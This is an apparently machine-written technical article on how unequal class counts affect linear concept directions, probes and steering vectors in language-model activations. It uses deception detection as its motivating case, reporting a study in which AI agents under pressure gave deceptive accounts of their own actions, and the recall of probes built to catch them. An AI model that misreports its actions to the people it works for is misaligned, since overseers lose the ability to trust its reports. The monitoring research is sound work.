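# Effects of class imbalance on estimates of linear concept directions

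## What a concept direction is and where class counts enter

A concept direction is a vector inside a neural network that points from inputs without some property towards inputs that have it. The vector's length doesn't matter. When a language model reads text, each of its layers turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of $d$ numbers called an activation, where $d$ is usually in the thousands. An activation is also a point in $d$-dimensional space. If the points from honest answers tend to lie in one region and the points from dishonest answers in another, the direction from the honest region to the dishonest one is a concept direction for dishonesty.

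Researchers use such vectors for probing and steering. In probing, they take the dot product of the vector with a new activation and treat the result as a score for how strongly the concept is present. In steering, they add the vector to the activation while the model runs, which pushes the model's behaviour towards the concept. For either use, they must first estimate the vector from labelled examples, some with the concept (positives) and some without (negatives). The numbers of positives and negatives are seldom equal, and the question is whether that imbalance damages the vector itself or only affects how people use it.

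Datasets of dishonest behavior can be very imbalanced. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase or clearing out an inbox, and applied pressure with, for example, a notice from a supposed superior or a corrupted file. They used another model to check each agent's report against the log of its actions. This judge reached a firm verdict on 405 runs of GPT-6 Astra and found 7 deceptive. It reached 472 verdicts for Claude Opus 5 and found no deception. A dataset like Astra's would provide $n_1 = 7$ positives and $n_0 = 398$ negatives for estimating a dishonesty direction, a positive share $\pi = n_1/(n_1+n_0)$ of 1.7%. Real cases of concealment and evasive wording were so scarce that Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash write extra ones before they trained probes.

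### Three estimators

The simplest estimate is the mean difference. Average the positive activations, average the negative ones, and subtract:

$$\delta = \hat\mu_1 - \hat\mu_0$$

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, call this mass-mean probing, and people who use it for steering call it contrastive activation addition. The formula depends only on the two averages, not on how widely the examples scatter around them.

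The discriminant direction, which comes from linear discriminant analysis (LDA), does use the scatter:

$$w_{\text{LDA}} = S^{-1}\delta, \qquad S = (1-\pi)\,S_0 + \pi\,S_1$$

$S_0$ and $S_1$ are the covariance matrices of the negatives and the positives. The pooled covariance $S$ is their average, weighted by class share as in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026). Multiplying $\delta$ by $S^{-1}$ shrinks its components along directions in which members of the same class vary a lot. The resulting direction maximises the ratio of between-class to within-class variance in the score.

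LDA requires estimating a covariance matrix with $d$ rows and $d$ columns. At $d = 4{,}096$ the matrix has more than eight million distinct entries, too many to estimate reliably from a few hundred examples, and with fewer examples than dimensions the estimated matrix has no inverse. The usual fix is to add a constant $\lambda$ to the diagonal before inverting. When $\lambda$ is very large, the covariance has almost no effect and the LDA direction approaches that of the mean difference. Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, accordingly treat the mean difference as LDA with a covariance that is a multiple of the identity matrix.

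Logistic regression skips the summaries and models the probability of a positive label directly:

$$P(y=1\mid h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

An optimiser searches for the $w$ and $b$ that make the observed labels most likely, usually with a penalty on the length of $w$. The fitted $w$ is the logistic direction. As *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out, this fit uses all the training activations, whereas the mean difference uses only the two class centres. Examples that the fit already classifies with confidence barely affect it, so the direction depends mostly on the examples near the boundary.

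With unlimited data from two Gaussian classes that share one covariance matrix, the logistic and discriminant directions are the same. If that covariance is also spherical, the mean difference points the same way. In real activations, these directions can differ. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares logistic directions with mean differences by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors (1 for parallel, 0 for perpendicular). Averaged over layers, the similarity was 0.99 for compassion in a Llama model but 0.80 for honesty in a Qwen model. Sadeghi and Becker compared the mean difference with a regularised discriminant direction in three models and found similarities of only 0.25 to 0.46. The estimated direction therefore depends a good deal on the choice of estimator, even before class counts are considered.

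### Direction and intercept

Each of these vectors gives a score, $w^\top h$. A yes-or-no decision also needs a cut-off, which is set by a constant $b$, called the intercept. The classifier flags the answer when $w^\top h + b > 0$.

In a two-dimensional example, honest activations form a cloud around (0, 0) and dishonest ones form a cloud of the same shape around (2, 0), so the mean difference points directly right. An unrelated feature, perhaps answer length, raises both coordinates together. Each cloud therefore slopes up and to the right, with a variance of 2 horizontally, a variance of 1 vertically, and a covariance of 1. The discriminant direction is then (2, −2), which is 45 degrees below the mean difference, because the downward component cancels the variation that the coordinates share. Marks and Tegmark used a similar picture to argue that logistic regression can miss the direction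 along which a model represents truth. The tilted direction still separates the two clouds better than the mean difference does. If the clouds are Gaussian, it raises the AUC, the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative, from 0.84 to 0.92.

The rule's boundary is a straight line perpendicular to $w$. Changing the direction of $w$ rotates the line, while changing $b$ only shifts it and leaves the ranking of the activations unchanged.

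Class counts enter the intercept openly. For LDA, lecture notes from Georgia Tech (2024) give a formula equivalent to

$$b = \tfrac12\,\hat\mu_0^\top S^{-1}\hat\mu_0 - \tfrac12\,\hat\mu_1^\top S^{-1}\hat\mu_1 + \log\frac{n_1}{n_0}$$

With equal counts, the logarithm is zero and the boundary runs midway between the two averages. With 7 positives and 398 negatives, it is −4.04. In the picture, honest answers score 0 on average and dishonest ones 4, both with a standard deviation of 2. The cut-off therefore moves from 2 to 6.04, past the average dishonest answer, and the share of dishonest answers flagged falls from 84% to 15%. A paper in the *Proceedings of the IJCAI 2017 Workshop* (2017) on class imbalance describes the same overshoot for classes whose means are not well separated.

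Plain accuracy is a poor measure of the harm done by shifting the cut-off. In the 7-to-398 mix, the shifted cut-off classifies 98.4% of answers correctly, hardly better than calling every answer honest (98.3%). On a test set with equal numbers of honest and dishonest answers, its accuracy drops to 58%, against 84% for the midway cut-off. The AUC is 0.92 in all of these cases because the order of the scores stays the same. The shifted cut-off makes the fewest total errors when 1.7% of answers are dishonest, so it is not a mistake under those conditions. It is a mistake when the mix at the time of use is different, or when a missed lie is worse than a false alarm.

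Both problems occur in experiments on language models. For one of the models in *PRISM* (2026), a paper on steering models that call external tools, always guessing the more common class is right 99.92% of the time. The paper instead chooses a layer by balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rates in the two classes. Cut-offs can also be badly placed for reasons other than class counts. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) used a default cut-off to test deception probes on unfamiliar kinds of lie. On one set of lies, a mean-difference probe ranked better than chance (AUC 0.62) but flagged almost none of them, while a logistic probe at a deeper layer ranked worse than chance (AUC 0.31) but flagged 76%. The number of lies flagged at one arbitrary cut-off is therefore poor evidence about a direction.

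Steering usually doesn't use the cut-off. Sadeghi and Becker, for example, replace the activation $h$ with $h + a\lVert h\rVert w$, where $a$ sets the strength, and this formula doesn't include $b$. Gated steering is the exception. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, the logistic intercept determines which tokens are steered, so a shifted threshold changes how often the model is steered but not the direction.

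### Three effects of unequal counts

The threshold shift in the example does not change the vector, and anyone who notices the shift can choose another cut-off. In *Linear Classifiers Under Infinite Imbalance*, Glasserman and Li (2021) likewise focus on the coefficients other than the constant, because any constant in a linear score can be absorbed into the threshold. Imbalance can degrade these remaining coefficients in two ways.

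One way class imbalance can affect an estimate is by changing the estimator's target, the direction it converges to as the data grow without limit at a fixed share of positives. If the target at a 1.7% share differs from the target at 50%, more data in the same mix will not remove the difference. The LDA formula is an obvious place for this to happen because its share-weighted covariance depends on $\pi$.

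The other is sampling noise. Seven activations give only a rough estimate of the average dishonest activation in a space of thousands of dimensions, and another seven would have given a different vector. This error shrinks as the number of positives grows. If both counts were a thousand times larger and the share stayed at 1.7%, the noise would nearly vanish, and any remaining discrepancy would be due to a changed target.

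The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Giving positives a large weight in the loss can change which direction is estimated, but it does not add any positive examples. Balancing the classes is a common precaution. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), for example, trains its probes on exactly 5,000 positives and 5,000 negatives per concept to rule out imbalance bias in both the direction and the accuracy estimate. Equal counts make accuracy easier to interpret. But the paper's probes are mean differences, and the class share does not appear in that formula, so it is not obvious what bias in the direction equal counts would prevent.

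### Two questions about balance

The question of whether to balance the classes can arise in two situations. In the first, a researcher can label 405 examples and choose how to divide them between the classes, such as 7 positives and 398 negatives or about 200 of each. In the second, only seven positives are available, and the researcher chooses between keeping all 398 negatives and discarding 391 of them to balance the classes.

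An experiment that varies the labelling budget cannot show whether to discard negatives, because going from 7 positives to 200 adds information about the rare class, which discarding negatives does not do. Discarding makes the negative average noisier and leaves the positive average exactly as noisy as before, so any benefit must come from something else, such as a better target.

Much of the earlier evidence does not address whether to discard examples from the larger class. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) note in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* that previous low-data studies of probes either shrank both classes together or stopped at a positive share of 5%. They instead fix the number of positives, at values from 1 to 150, and compare an equal number of negatives with a large stock of them (1,750 ordinary emails in a spam task and 340 honest answers in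 an honesty task). Glasserman and Li study the mathematical limit of this situation, in which the rare class stays fixed and the common class grows without bound.

### Measures of a direction's quality

AUC is the usual measure because it needs no cut-off. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, write it as one minus an average false-positive rate. Take each positive's score in turn as the cut-off, record the fraction of negatives above it, and average. The class mix of the test set does not enter, so a balanced test set and a lopsided one estimate the same number. AUC also weighs every misordered pair alike, wherever in the ranking the pair falls, and a monitor that can act on only a few alarms cares mostly about the top. In a simulation with rare positives in *Metrics reloaded* (2022), an AUC of 0.95 went with an average precision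 of 0.32. (Precision is the fraction of flagged examples that really are positive, here averaged over cut-offs.)

AUC also has a ceiling. When the classes are far apart, quite different directions all score close to 1, so AUC can't be used to distinguish them.

Recall at a fixed false-positive rate measures performance at the top of the ranking. The cut-off is the score that, say, 1% of negatives exceed, and recall is the fraction of positives that exceed it. This measure can differ widely from AUC. In the deception results of Zhang and colleagues, the probe for outright false claims had an AUC of 0.979 but caught 18.9% of deceptive runs at a 1% false-positive rate, 56.8% at 2% and all of them at 5%. (They set the rate on single turns of honest behaviour and counted catches over whole runs.) The 18.9% is 7 of 37 runs, so one more catch would have added almost three points. Recall in this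 region is therefore noisy when positives are few, whether in the test set or in training.

Cosine similarity compares vectors without any test data. Between random vectors in thousands of dimensions it is close to zero, so even 0.25 is far from chance. But it treats every direction of error as equally serious, and for detection they are not. The two-dimensional clouds make the point:

| Direction | Cosine with the mean difference | AUC | Recall at 1% false positives |
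|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the mean difference | 1.00 | 0.84 | 18% |
| (1, −1), the discriminant direction | 0.71 | 0.92 | 37% |
| (1, 1), tilted the other way | 0.71 | 0.74 | 8% |

Two vectors at the same angle from the mean difference can differ as detectors, with one performing better than the mean difference and the other worse. A direction that detects a concept well also does not necessarily steer the model well. For truthfulness, Sadeghi and Becker found that a direction close to their best probe moved the model's preference for true answers only 21 to 64% as far as the mean difference did, when both had the same side effect on unrelated text.

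A cosine also needs a reference vector, which depends on the effect being studied. To isolate sampling noise, the reference is the direction the same estimator would reach with unlimited data at the same positive share. A change in the target is measured by the cosine between two such unlimited-data directions, one for each positive share being compared.

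## Which directions change with the class ratio when data are unlimited

With unlimited examples there is no sampling noise, so the class ratio can affect a direction only by changing the estimator's target. The calculations in this section vary the positive share $\pi$ and keep the distributions of positive and negative activations fixed. The positives have mean $\mu_1$ and covariance $\Sigma_1$, and the negatives have mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$.

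Real datasets can break this assumption. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, give the example of a study that compares liver-cancer patients from a hospital with a random sample of the US population. The two groups also differ in how readily people seek medical care. A similar problem arises if a researcher enlarges a set of honest answers by adding answers to easier questions. The additions move $\mu_0$, which changes the direction for a reason unrelated to the class counts.

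### Class shares in Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule splits the log-odds that an activation $h$ is positive into two parts:

$$\log\frac{P(y=1\mid h)}{P(y=0\mid h)} = \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} + \log\frac{f_1(h)}{f_0(h)}$$

Here $f_1$ and $f_0$ are the probability densities of positive and negative activations. The class share appears only in the term $\log(\pi/(1-\pi))$, which is the same for every activation. Changing the share therefore shifts all the log-odds by the same amount, without changing their order.

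LDA assumes that both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance $\Sigma$. The quadratic terms in the two densities then cancel, which leaves a linear function of $h$:

$$\log\frac{f_1(h)}{f_0(h)} = \delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}h - \tfrac12\left(\mu_1^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_1 - \mu_0^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_0\right)$$

The LDA direction is $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, which doesn't contain $\pi$. Gyamfi, Brusey and colleagues (2019) derive LDA in this way in *A dynamic linear model for heteroscedastic LDA under class imbalance*, and the class shares also appear only in their threshold.

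Logistic regression needs a weaker assumption. The class densities can have any shape as long as the logarithm of their ratio is linear in $h$. *Statistical inference for case-control logistic regression via integrating external summary data* (2024) expresses this as $f_1(h) = \exp(a + w^\top h)\,f_0(h)$. The two densities alone determine $w$, so if the model is well specified, the logistic direction converges to the same $w$ at every class ratio.

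According to *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), Kagan proved in 2001 that the logistic curve is the only curve for turning a linear score into a probability that has this property. Probit regression uses the cumulative normal curve instead, so its slopes can change with the class ratio even when its model is correct.

### Correcting the intercept

Since only the intercept is wrong, a formula can repair it. Suppose the training data have a positive share of $\pi$, but the detector will run where the share is $\tau$. The correction in King and Zeng's paper is

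$$b_{\text{corrected}} = \hat b - \log\left[\frac{1-\tau}{\tau}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\right]$$

and the direction stays as it is. If a researcher trains a probe on balanced classes and uses it on the 7-to-398 mix, the correction subtracts 4.04 from the intercept, the same shift as in the LDA example. In the reverse case, it adds 4.04.

A researcher who chose the class ratio of the training data can't estimate $\tau$ from those data and has to get it elsewhere, such as from an audit of a random sample. King and Zeng could easily find $\tau$ because their data on pairs of countries since the Second World War contained 303,814 observations, of which 1,042 were at war. If they had kept all the wars and an equal number of peaceful observations, the correction would have been 5.67.

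### The mean difference

The population mean difference, $\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$, depends only on the average of each class. Adding more negatives from the same distribution doesn't change $\mu_0$, so $\delta$ is the same whether positives make up 50% of the data or 0.1%. This holds for distributions of any shape, a guarantee that LDA and logistic regression lack. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* used balanced datasets, which therefore weren't needed to prevent bias in this direction.

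A researcher might subtract the grand mean, the average of all examples, instead of the negative mean. The result is

$$\mu_1 - \left[(1-\pi)\mu_0 + \pi\mu_1\right] = (1-\pi)\,\delta$$

The vector still points along $\delta$ but is shorter. Its length is half that of $\delta$ in a balanced dataset and 98% of it at a share of 1.7%. The same identity holds exactly for averages from a finite sample. Cosine similarity and AUC don't depend on length, so neither changes. But if a researcher steers by adding the raw vector to the activations with a fixed multiplier, the shift will be almost twice as large with the imbalanced dataset as with the balanced one.

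### When the discriminant direction turns

The derivation of LDA assumed one covariance matrix for both classes. If the covariances differ, the pooled covariance depends on the class shares, and the target becomes

$$w(\pi) = \left[(1-\pi)\Sigma_0 + \pi\Sigma_1\right]^{-1}\delta$$

Suppose the class means differ by $\delta = (1, 1)$. The negatives have variance 1 horizontally and 4 vertically, the positives have variance 4 horizontally and 1 vertically, and the coordinates are uncorrelated within each class. At $\pi = 0.5$ the pooled variance is 2.5 in both coordinates, so LDA treats them alike and its direction lies at 45 degrees, the same as the mean difference.

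At $\pi = 0.05$, most examples are negative, and the pooled variances are 1.15 and 3.85. Dividing each coordinate of $\delta$ by its variance gives $(0.870, 0.260)$, which lies 16.6 degrees above the horizontal. The direction has turned by 28 degrees, although neither class's distribution has changed.

Gyamfi and colleagues give a formula for how fast the direction moves as the weights on the two covariances change. In the present notation, with $S$ for the pooled covariance, it is

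$$\frac{dw}{d\pi} = S^{-1}(\Sigma_0 - \Sigma_1)\,S^{-1}\delta$$

This is zero when the two classes have equal covariances. If one covariance is a multiple of the other, the discriminant direction $w$ changes in length but doesn't turn. It also doesn't turn if $\delta$ lies along a principal axis that the two classes share, because each covariance then only rescales $\delta$. Otherwise $w$ generally turns, and the two factors of $S^{-1}$ make it most sensitive along directions with little within-class variance.

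### The direction with the highest AUC

A turn is harmful only if it moves the direction away from something better. For Gaussian classes, the direction with the highest AUC has an exact formula. Draw one positive and one negative at random and subtract the negative's score from the positive's. The difference is Gaussian, with mean $w^\top\delta$ and variance $w^\top\Sigma_0 w + w^\top\Sigma_1 w$. AUC is the probability that this difference exceeds zero:

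$$\text{AUC}(w) = \Phi\left(\frac{w^\top\delta}{\sqrt{w^\top(\Sigma_0+\Sigma_1)\,w}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. To find the best $w$, set $A = \Sigma_0 + \Sigma_1$ and $u = A^{1/2}w$. The fraction becomes the dot product of $u/\lVert u\rVert$ with $A^{-1/2}\delta$, which is largest when the two vectors are parallel. Hence

$$w_{\text{AUC}} \propto (\Sigma_0+\Sigma_1)^{-1}\delta$$

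*Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate* (2019) credits this result to Su and Liu (1993), and *ROC curve analysis for functional markers* (2024) gives the AUC that this direction attains, $\Phi\big(\sqrt{\delta^\top(\Sigma_0+\Sigma_1)^{-1}\delta}\big)$. A weaker result holds beyond Gaussian data. *Maximizing the magnitude of Strictly Standardized Mean Difference of a Linear Combination* (Zhang, 2026) shows that for scores with a single-peaked distribution and finite variance, the same direction maximises a lower bound on the AUC.

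The two covariances have equal weight in the formula because AUC always compares one positive with one negative, however many of each there are. At $\pi = 0.5$ the pooled covariance is half of $\Sigma_0+\Sigma_1$, so LDA finds the AUC-optimal direction. At other shares, it usually doesn't. The table continues the two-dimensional example, with angles measured from the horizontal:

| Positive share | Discriminant direction | AUC | Recall at 1% false positives |
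|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45.0° | 0.736 | 8% |
| 20% | 25.2° | 0.724 | 20% |
| 5% | 16.6° | 0.711 | 24% |
| approaching 0 | 14.0° | 0.706 | 25% |
| 95% | 73.4° | 0.711 | 0.2% |

When the share of positives drops to 5%, the direction turns by 28 degrees, but the AUC falls only from 0.736 to 0.711. Most of the possible loss in AUC has occurred by that point, because the direction approaches a limit, $\Sigma_0^{-1}\delta$, as positives become rarer.

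Recall at a 1% false-positive rate, by contrast, triples. When positives are rare, LDA avoids directions in which the negatives vary, so the negative scores bunch together and the cut-off that only 1% of them exceed can be lower relative to the positive scores. In this example, the positives also happen to spread widely along the new direction, so more of them pass the cut-off. When negatives are rare instead, the AUC is the same but recall is almost zero (last row).

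Part of this holds for Gaussian classes in general. Setting the cut-off at the average positive score gives 50% recall and a false-positive rate of $1-\Phi\big(w^\top\delta/\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma_0 w}\big)$. The direction $\Sigma_0^{-1}\delta$ minimizes this rate. In the example, this direction gives a false-positive rate of 13%, compared with 19% for the AUC-optimal direction. A researcher who needs few false alarms might therefore prefer the direction that LDA finds in an imbalanced dataset.

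No single direction is best for every purpose here. According to *Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate*, Su and Liu showed that for Gaussian classes with proportional covariances, one linear score has the highest recall at every false-positive rate. Otherwise, the best direction can depend on the false-positive rate or, if the goal is to minimize total errors, on the class mix at the time of use. Gyamfi and colleagues note that the best linear rule for minimizing total errors has the form $(s_0\Sigma_0+s_1\Sigma_1)^{-1}\delta$, but no closed formula gives the weights $s_0$ and $s_1$. A common search method considers only non-negative weights that sum to 1, and they point out that the best weights under imbalance can lie outside that range.

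When data are unlimited, a researcher who wants the highest AUC can compute the two class covariances separately and average them with equal weights, without discarding negatives. With few positives, the estimate of $\Sigma_1$ is noisy, and researchers have disagreed about whether rebalancing helps LDA in practice.

Zhang's simulation does not show a direction changing with the class ratio, although it seems to. Zhang drew 80 positives and 320 negatives from classes with different covariances. The linear discriminant analysis (LDA) direction was 11.1 degrees from the estimated AUC-optimal direction, while the logistic direction was 0.5 degrees from it. Every method had an AUC of about 0.93. Zhang attributes the LDA gap to the method's size-weighted covariance.

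But the population mean difference in that simulation is $(3, 0)$ and both covariance matrices are diagonal, so the classes share a principal axis along the mean difference. With unlimited data, LDA and the AUC formula would both give the horizontal direction at every class ratio. The 11.1 degrees must therefore come from chance variation in the 400 points. LDA tilted further because its pooled variances are 3.3 horizontally and 1.0 vertically, so it multiplies any chance vertical component of the mean difference by 3.3 relative to the horizontal one. With the summed covariance, that factor is only 1.3. The simulation is evidence that imbalance can amplify sampling noise, but it provides little evidence about whether imbalance changes the direction being estimated.

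### Logistic regression when the model is wrong

In the two-dimensional example with $\delta = (1,1)$, the log-density ratio for an activation at $(x, y)$ is

$$\log\frac{f_1}{f_0} = \tfrac38\left(x^2-y^2\right) + \tfrac14 x + y - \tfrac58$$

Because of the squared terms, a logistic model with a linear score is misspecified, and its direction is no longer guaranteed to stay constant as the class ratio changes. *Local case-control sampling* (2013) explains that the fitted coefficients generally converge to three different sets of values when the classes are sampled equally, when twice as many negatives as positives are sampled, and when the full data are used. Correcting the intercept afterwards doesn't remove these differences. *Sequential Testing for Assessing the Incremental Value of Biomarkers* (2025) makes the same point about medical risk models, and both papers trace it to Xie and Manski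 (1989).

The direction fitted by logistic regression can change with the class ratio even though a new ratio only adds a constant to the true log-odds. *Finite-sample equivalence in statistical models for presence-only data* (2012) explains why. Logistic regression fits probabilities, and a constant shift in log-odds changes probabilities by different amounts in different places. The fit depends mostly on the region near its boundary, where the probability is about 0.5. When positives become rarer, this region moves towards activations that look more strongly positive. If the true log-odds are curved, their slope is different in the new region, and so is the slope of the best linear approximation.

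How much the direction turns depends on the curvature, and none of these results gives a general bound. Glasserman and Li studied the extreme case, the limit in which negatives vastly outnumber positives. For moderate imbalance, a sensible check is to fit the probe at two artificial class ratios with plenty of data and compare the directions. A large angle between them would reveal misspecification, but a small one wouldn't rule it out.

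### Total covariance and least squares

Some methods use the covariance of the whole dataset, without separating the classes. This total covariance combines the scatter within classes with the distance between them. A positive's class mean differs from the grand mean by $(1-\pi)\delta$, and a negative's differs by $-\pi\delta$. The variation between class means is therefore

$$\pi(1-\pi)^2\,\delta\delta^\top + (1-\pi)\pi^2\,\delta\delta^\top = \pi(1-\pi)\,\delta\delta^\top$$

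and adding the pooled covariance gives

$$\Sigma_{\text{tot}} = (1-\pi)\Sigma_0 + \pi\Sigma_1 + \pi(1-\pi)\,\delta\delta^\top = S + \pi(1-\pi)\,\delta\delta^\top$$

The factor $\pi(1-\pi)$ is 0.25 for balanced classes, 0.0475 when positives make up 5% of the data and 0.017 when they make up 1.7%. The concept's contribution to the total covariance therefore shrinks quickly as positives become rare. Whether this changes the estimated direction depends on the method.

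Least-squares regression on the labels is not affected by the shrinkage. With labels of 0 and 1, the covariance between activations and labels is $\pi(1-\pi)\delta$, so the regression direction is proportional to $\Sigma_{\text{tot}}^{-1}\delta$. To compare it with LDA, multiply the discriminant direction by the total covariance:

$$\Sigma_{\text{tot}}\,S^{-1}\delta = \left[1 + \pi(1-\pi)\,\delta^\top S^{-1}\delta\right]\delta$$

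The result is a multiple of $\delta$, so $\Sigma_{\text{tot}}^{-1}\delta$ and $S^{-1}\delta$ are parallel. Least squares and LDA give the same direction at any class ratio.

Treder (2018), in *Cross-validation in high-dimensional spaces*, proves the same equivalence for finite samples and for any two distinct numbers used as class labels. The equivalence also holds with a matching ridge penalty, which corresponds to adding a constant to the diagonal of the within-class scatter matrix. When the class counts are unequal, only the intercepts differ. Treder's statement that class proportions do not affect the direction is true only if the within-class scatter is held fixed, and the scatter depends on the proportions when the class covariances differ. In the two-dimensional example, the least-squares and LDA directions both turn from 45 to 16.6 degrees.

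### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a dataset varies most, without using labels. It can find a concept only if the concept accounts for enough of the total variance. Suppose that $\delta = (3, 0)$ and that both classes have variance 1 horizontally and 2 vertically. The total horizontal variance is $1 + 9\pi(1-\pi)$. For balanced classes this is 3.25, which exceeds the vertical variance of 2, so the leading component is horizontal and separates the classes with an AUC of 0.98. At a 5% share, the horizontal variance is only 1.43, so the leading component is vertical and its AUC is 0.5. The direction jumps by 90 degrees at a share of about 12.7%.

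Luo and Durrant (2017), in *Maximum Margin Principal Components*, analyse a setting of this kind and note that PCA works poorly under imbalance because the between-class term shrinks. Dong, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Kernelised covariance matrices, dimension reduction and imbalanced spectral clustering*, explain why by writing the covariance as an average over pairs of points. Only pairs with one point from each cluster contain information about the distance between clusters. These make up half of all pairs in a balanced dataset, but only 9.5% when the smaller cluster has 5% of the points.

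PCA can also miss the concept direction when the classes are balanced. *On Using Principal Components before Separating a Mixture* (Chang, 1983) proved for two Gaussian classes that the components with the most variance need not contain the most information about the separation. Imbalance doesn't always prevent PCA from finding $\delta$. According to *Automatic sparse PCA for high-dimensional data* (2022), the leading component aligns with $\delta$ as the number of dimensions grows, provided that the largest variance within either class becomes negligible compared with the squared distance between the means. PCA is most likely to miss a concept that is both rare and weak compared with other variation.

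One of Luo and Durrant's methods uses labels to avoid this problem. It subtracts every positive from every negative and applies PCA to the differences without centring them. With unlimited data, the matrix it analyses is proportional to $\Sigma_0+\Sigma_1+\delta\delta^\top$, which doesn't depend on the class share. In the example, the horizontal entry is 11 and the vertical one is 4, so the method finds the concept at any ratio. Dong and colleagues approximate this without labels by keeping only pairs of points that are far apart.

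### Mahalanobis cosine similarity

Imbalance can also distort the comparison of two directions, even when neither direction has changed. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, study a version of cosine similarity that takes the data's covariance into account:

$$\text{MCS}(u,v) = \frac{u^\top\Sigma_{\text{tot}}v}{\sqrt{u^\top\Sigma_{\text{tot}}u}\,\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma_{\text{tot}}v}}$$

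This is the correlation between the scores from $u$ and $v$ on the same dataset. Ying and colleagues trained a probe on one dataset and compared it with a reference probe trained on a second. On activations from three language models, this similarity predicted the first probe's AUC on the second dataset almost linearly, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.93 in every condition. For ordinary cosine similarity, $R^2$ was as low as 0.06.

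Their datasets were all roughly balanced. An appendix works out what strong imbalance would do. Let $s = w^\top\delta/\sqrt{w^\top S w}$ measure how well the tested probe $w$ separates the classes, and let $z$ be the highest value that any direction can reach, which belongs to the discriminant direction. The similarity between the two is

$$\text{MCS} = \frac{s}{z}\sqrt{\frac{1+\pi(1-\pi)z^2}{1+\pi(1-\pi)s^2}}$$

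Lowering $\pi$ from 0.5 to 0.01 makes the factor $\pi(1-\pi)$ 25 times smaller. For a probe with $s = 2$ and a reference with $z = 20$, the similarity drops from 0.71 to 0.22. If the two classes share a covariance matrix, the probe's AUC is 0.92 at both class ratios. A low similarity on an imbalanced dataset can therefore result from the class ratio rather than a poor probe.

Ying and colleagues also simulated Gaussian data with positive shares of 50%, 10%, 2% and 0.4%. The relation between similarity and AUC became steeper as positives became rarer, and a single line fitted to all the results had an $R^2$ of 0.84. If both $\Sigma_{\text{tot}}$ and the discriminant reference were computed with equal total weight for each class, the factor of 0.25 would be restored and similarities would be comparable across datasets with different class ratios.

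## Logistic regression when negatives vastly outnumber positives

A misspecified logistic model can converge to a different direction at every class ratio. No general formula gives the direction at an intermediate ratio, but there is one for the extreme case. In *Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression*, Owen (2007) held the $n_1$ positives fixed, let the number of negatives $n_0$ grow without bound, and derived the limiting behavior of the coefficients.

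### Owen's limit

In a fitted logistic regression, the predicted probabilities of all the examples sum to the number of positives, $n_1$. The activations, weighted by these probabilities, sum to $n_1\hat\mu_1$, the total of the positive activations.

When $n_0$ is huge, the intercept $b$ must be very negative, because otherwise the predicted probabilities would add up to far more than $n_1$. For very negative $z$, $\sigma(z)$ is almost exactly $e^z$. The few positives also contribute almost nothing to the sums of probabilities. The two equations become

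$$n_0\,e^b\,E_0\big[e^{w^\top h}\big] = n_1, \qquad n_0\,e^b\,E_0\big[h\,e^{w^\top h}\big] = n_1\hat\mu_1$$

where $E_0$ is the average over the distribution of negatives. The first equation gives $b = -\log n_0 + \log n_1 - \log E_0[e^{w^\top h}]$, so the intercept falls like $-\log n_0$. Dividing the second equation by the first removes the intercept and both counts:

$$\frac{E_0\big[h\,e^{w^\top h}\big]}{E_0\big[e^{w^\top h}\big]} = \hat\mu_1$$

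The left side is a weighted average of the negatives, with more weight on those further along $w$. Statisticians call this reweighting an exponential tilt. The limiting $w$ is the vector whose tilt makes the mean of the negatives equal to the mean of the positives.

For Gaussian negatives, the tilt has a simple effect: it shifts the mean from $\mu_0$ to $\mu_0 + \Sigma_0 w$ and leaves the covariance alone. Setting the new mean equal to $\hat\mu_1$ gives

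$$w = \Sigma_0^{-1}(\hat\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

This is the discriminant direction with the negatives' covariance in place of the pooled covariance. The positives don't have to be Gaussian, and their covariance $\Sigma_1$ doesn't appear.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, $\Sigma_0 = \text{diag}(1, 4)$ and the means differ by $(1, 1)$. With enough positives to estimate their mean accurately, the limit of the logistic direction under extreme imbalance is $(1, 0.25)$, 14 degrees above the horizontal. At balanced classes, the logistic direction lies at 45 degrees, because swapping the two coordinates and the two classes gives the same problem, apart from a shift. Extreme imbalance therefore turns the logistic direction by 31 degrees, the same amount as the LDA direction. If negatives were the rare class instead, $\Sigma_1$ would replace $\Sigma_0$ and the limit would lie at 76 degrees.

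Owen illustrated the convergence with a single positive at $x = 1$ and $n_0$ negatives spaced like a standard normal distribution. The formula predicts a slope of 1.

| Negatives | Intercept | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −3.19 | 1.5746 |
| 100 | −5.15 | 1.0706 |
| 1,000 | −7.42 | 1.0108 |
| 10,000 | −9.71 | 1.0017 |
| 100,000 | −12.01 | 1.0003 |

By the end of the table, each tenfold increase in negatives lowers the intercept by about 2.3 ($\log 10$) and barely changes the slope. The table shows how quickly the fit approaches its limit, but not how imbalance affects angles, because a slope on a single feature can change in size but cannot rotate.

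### When the limit fails

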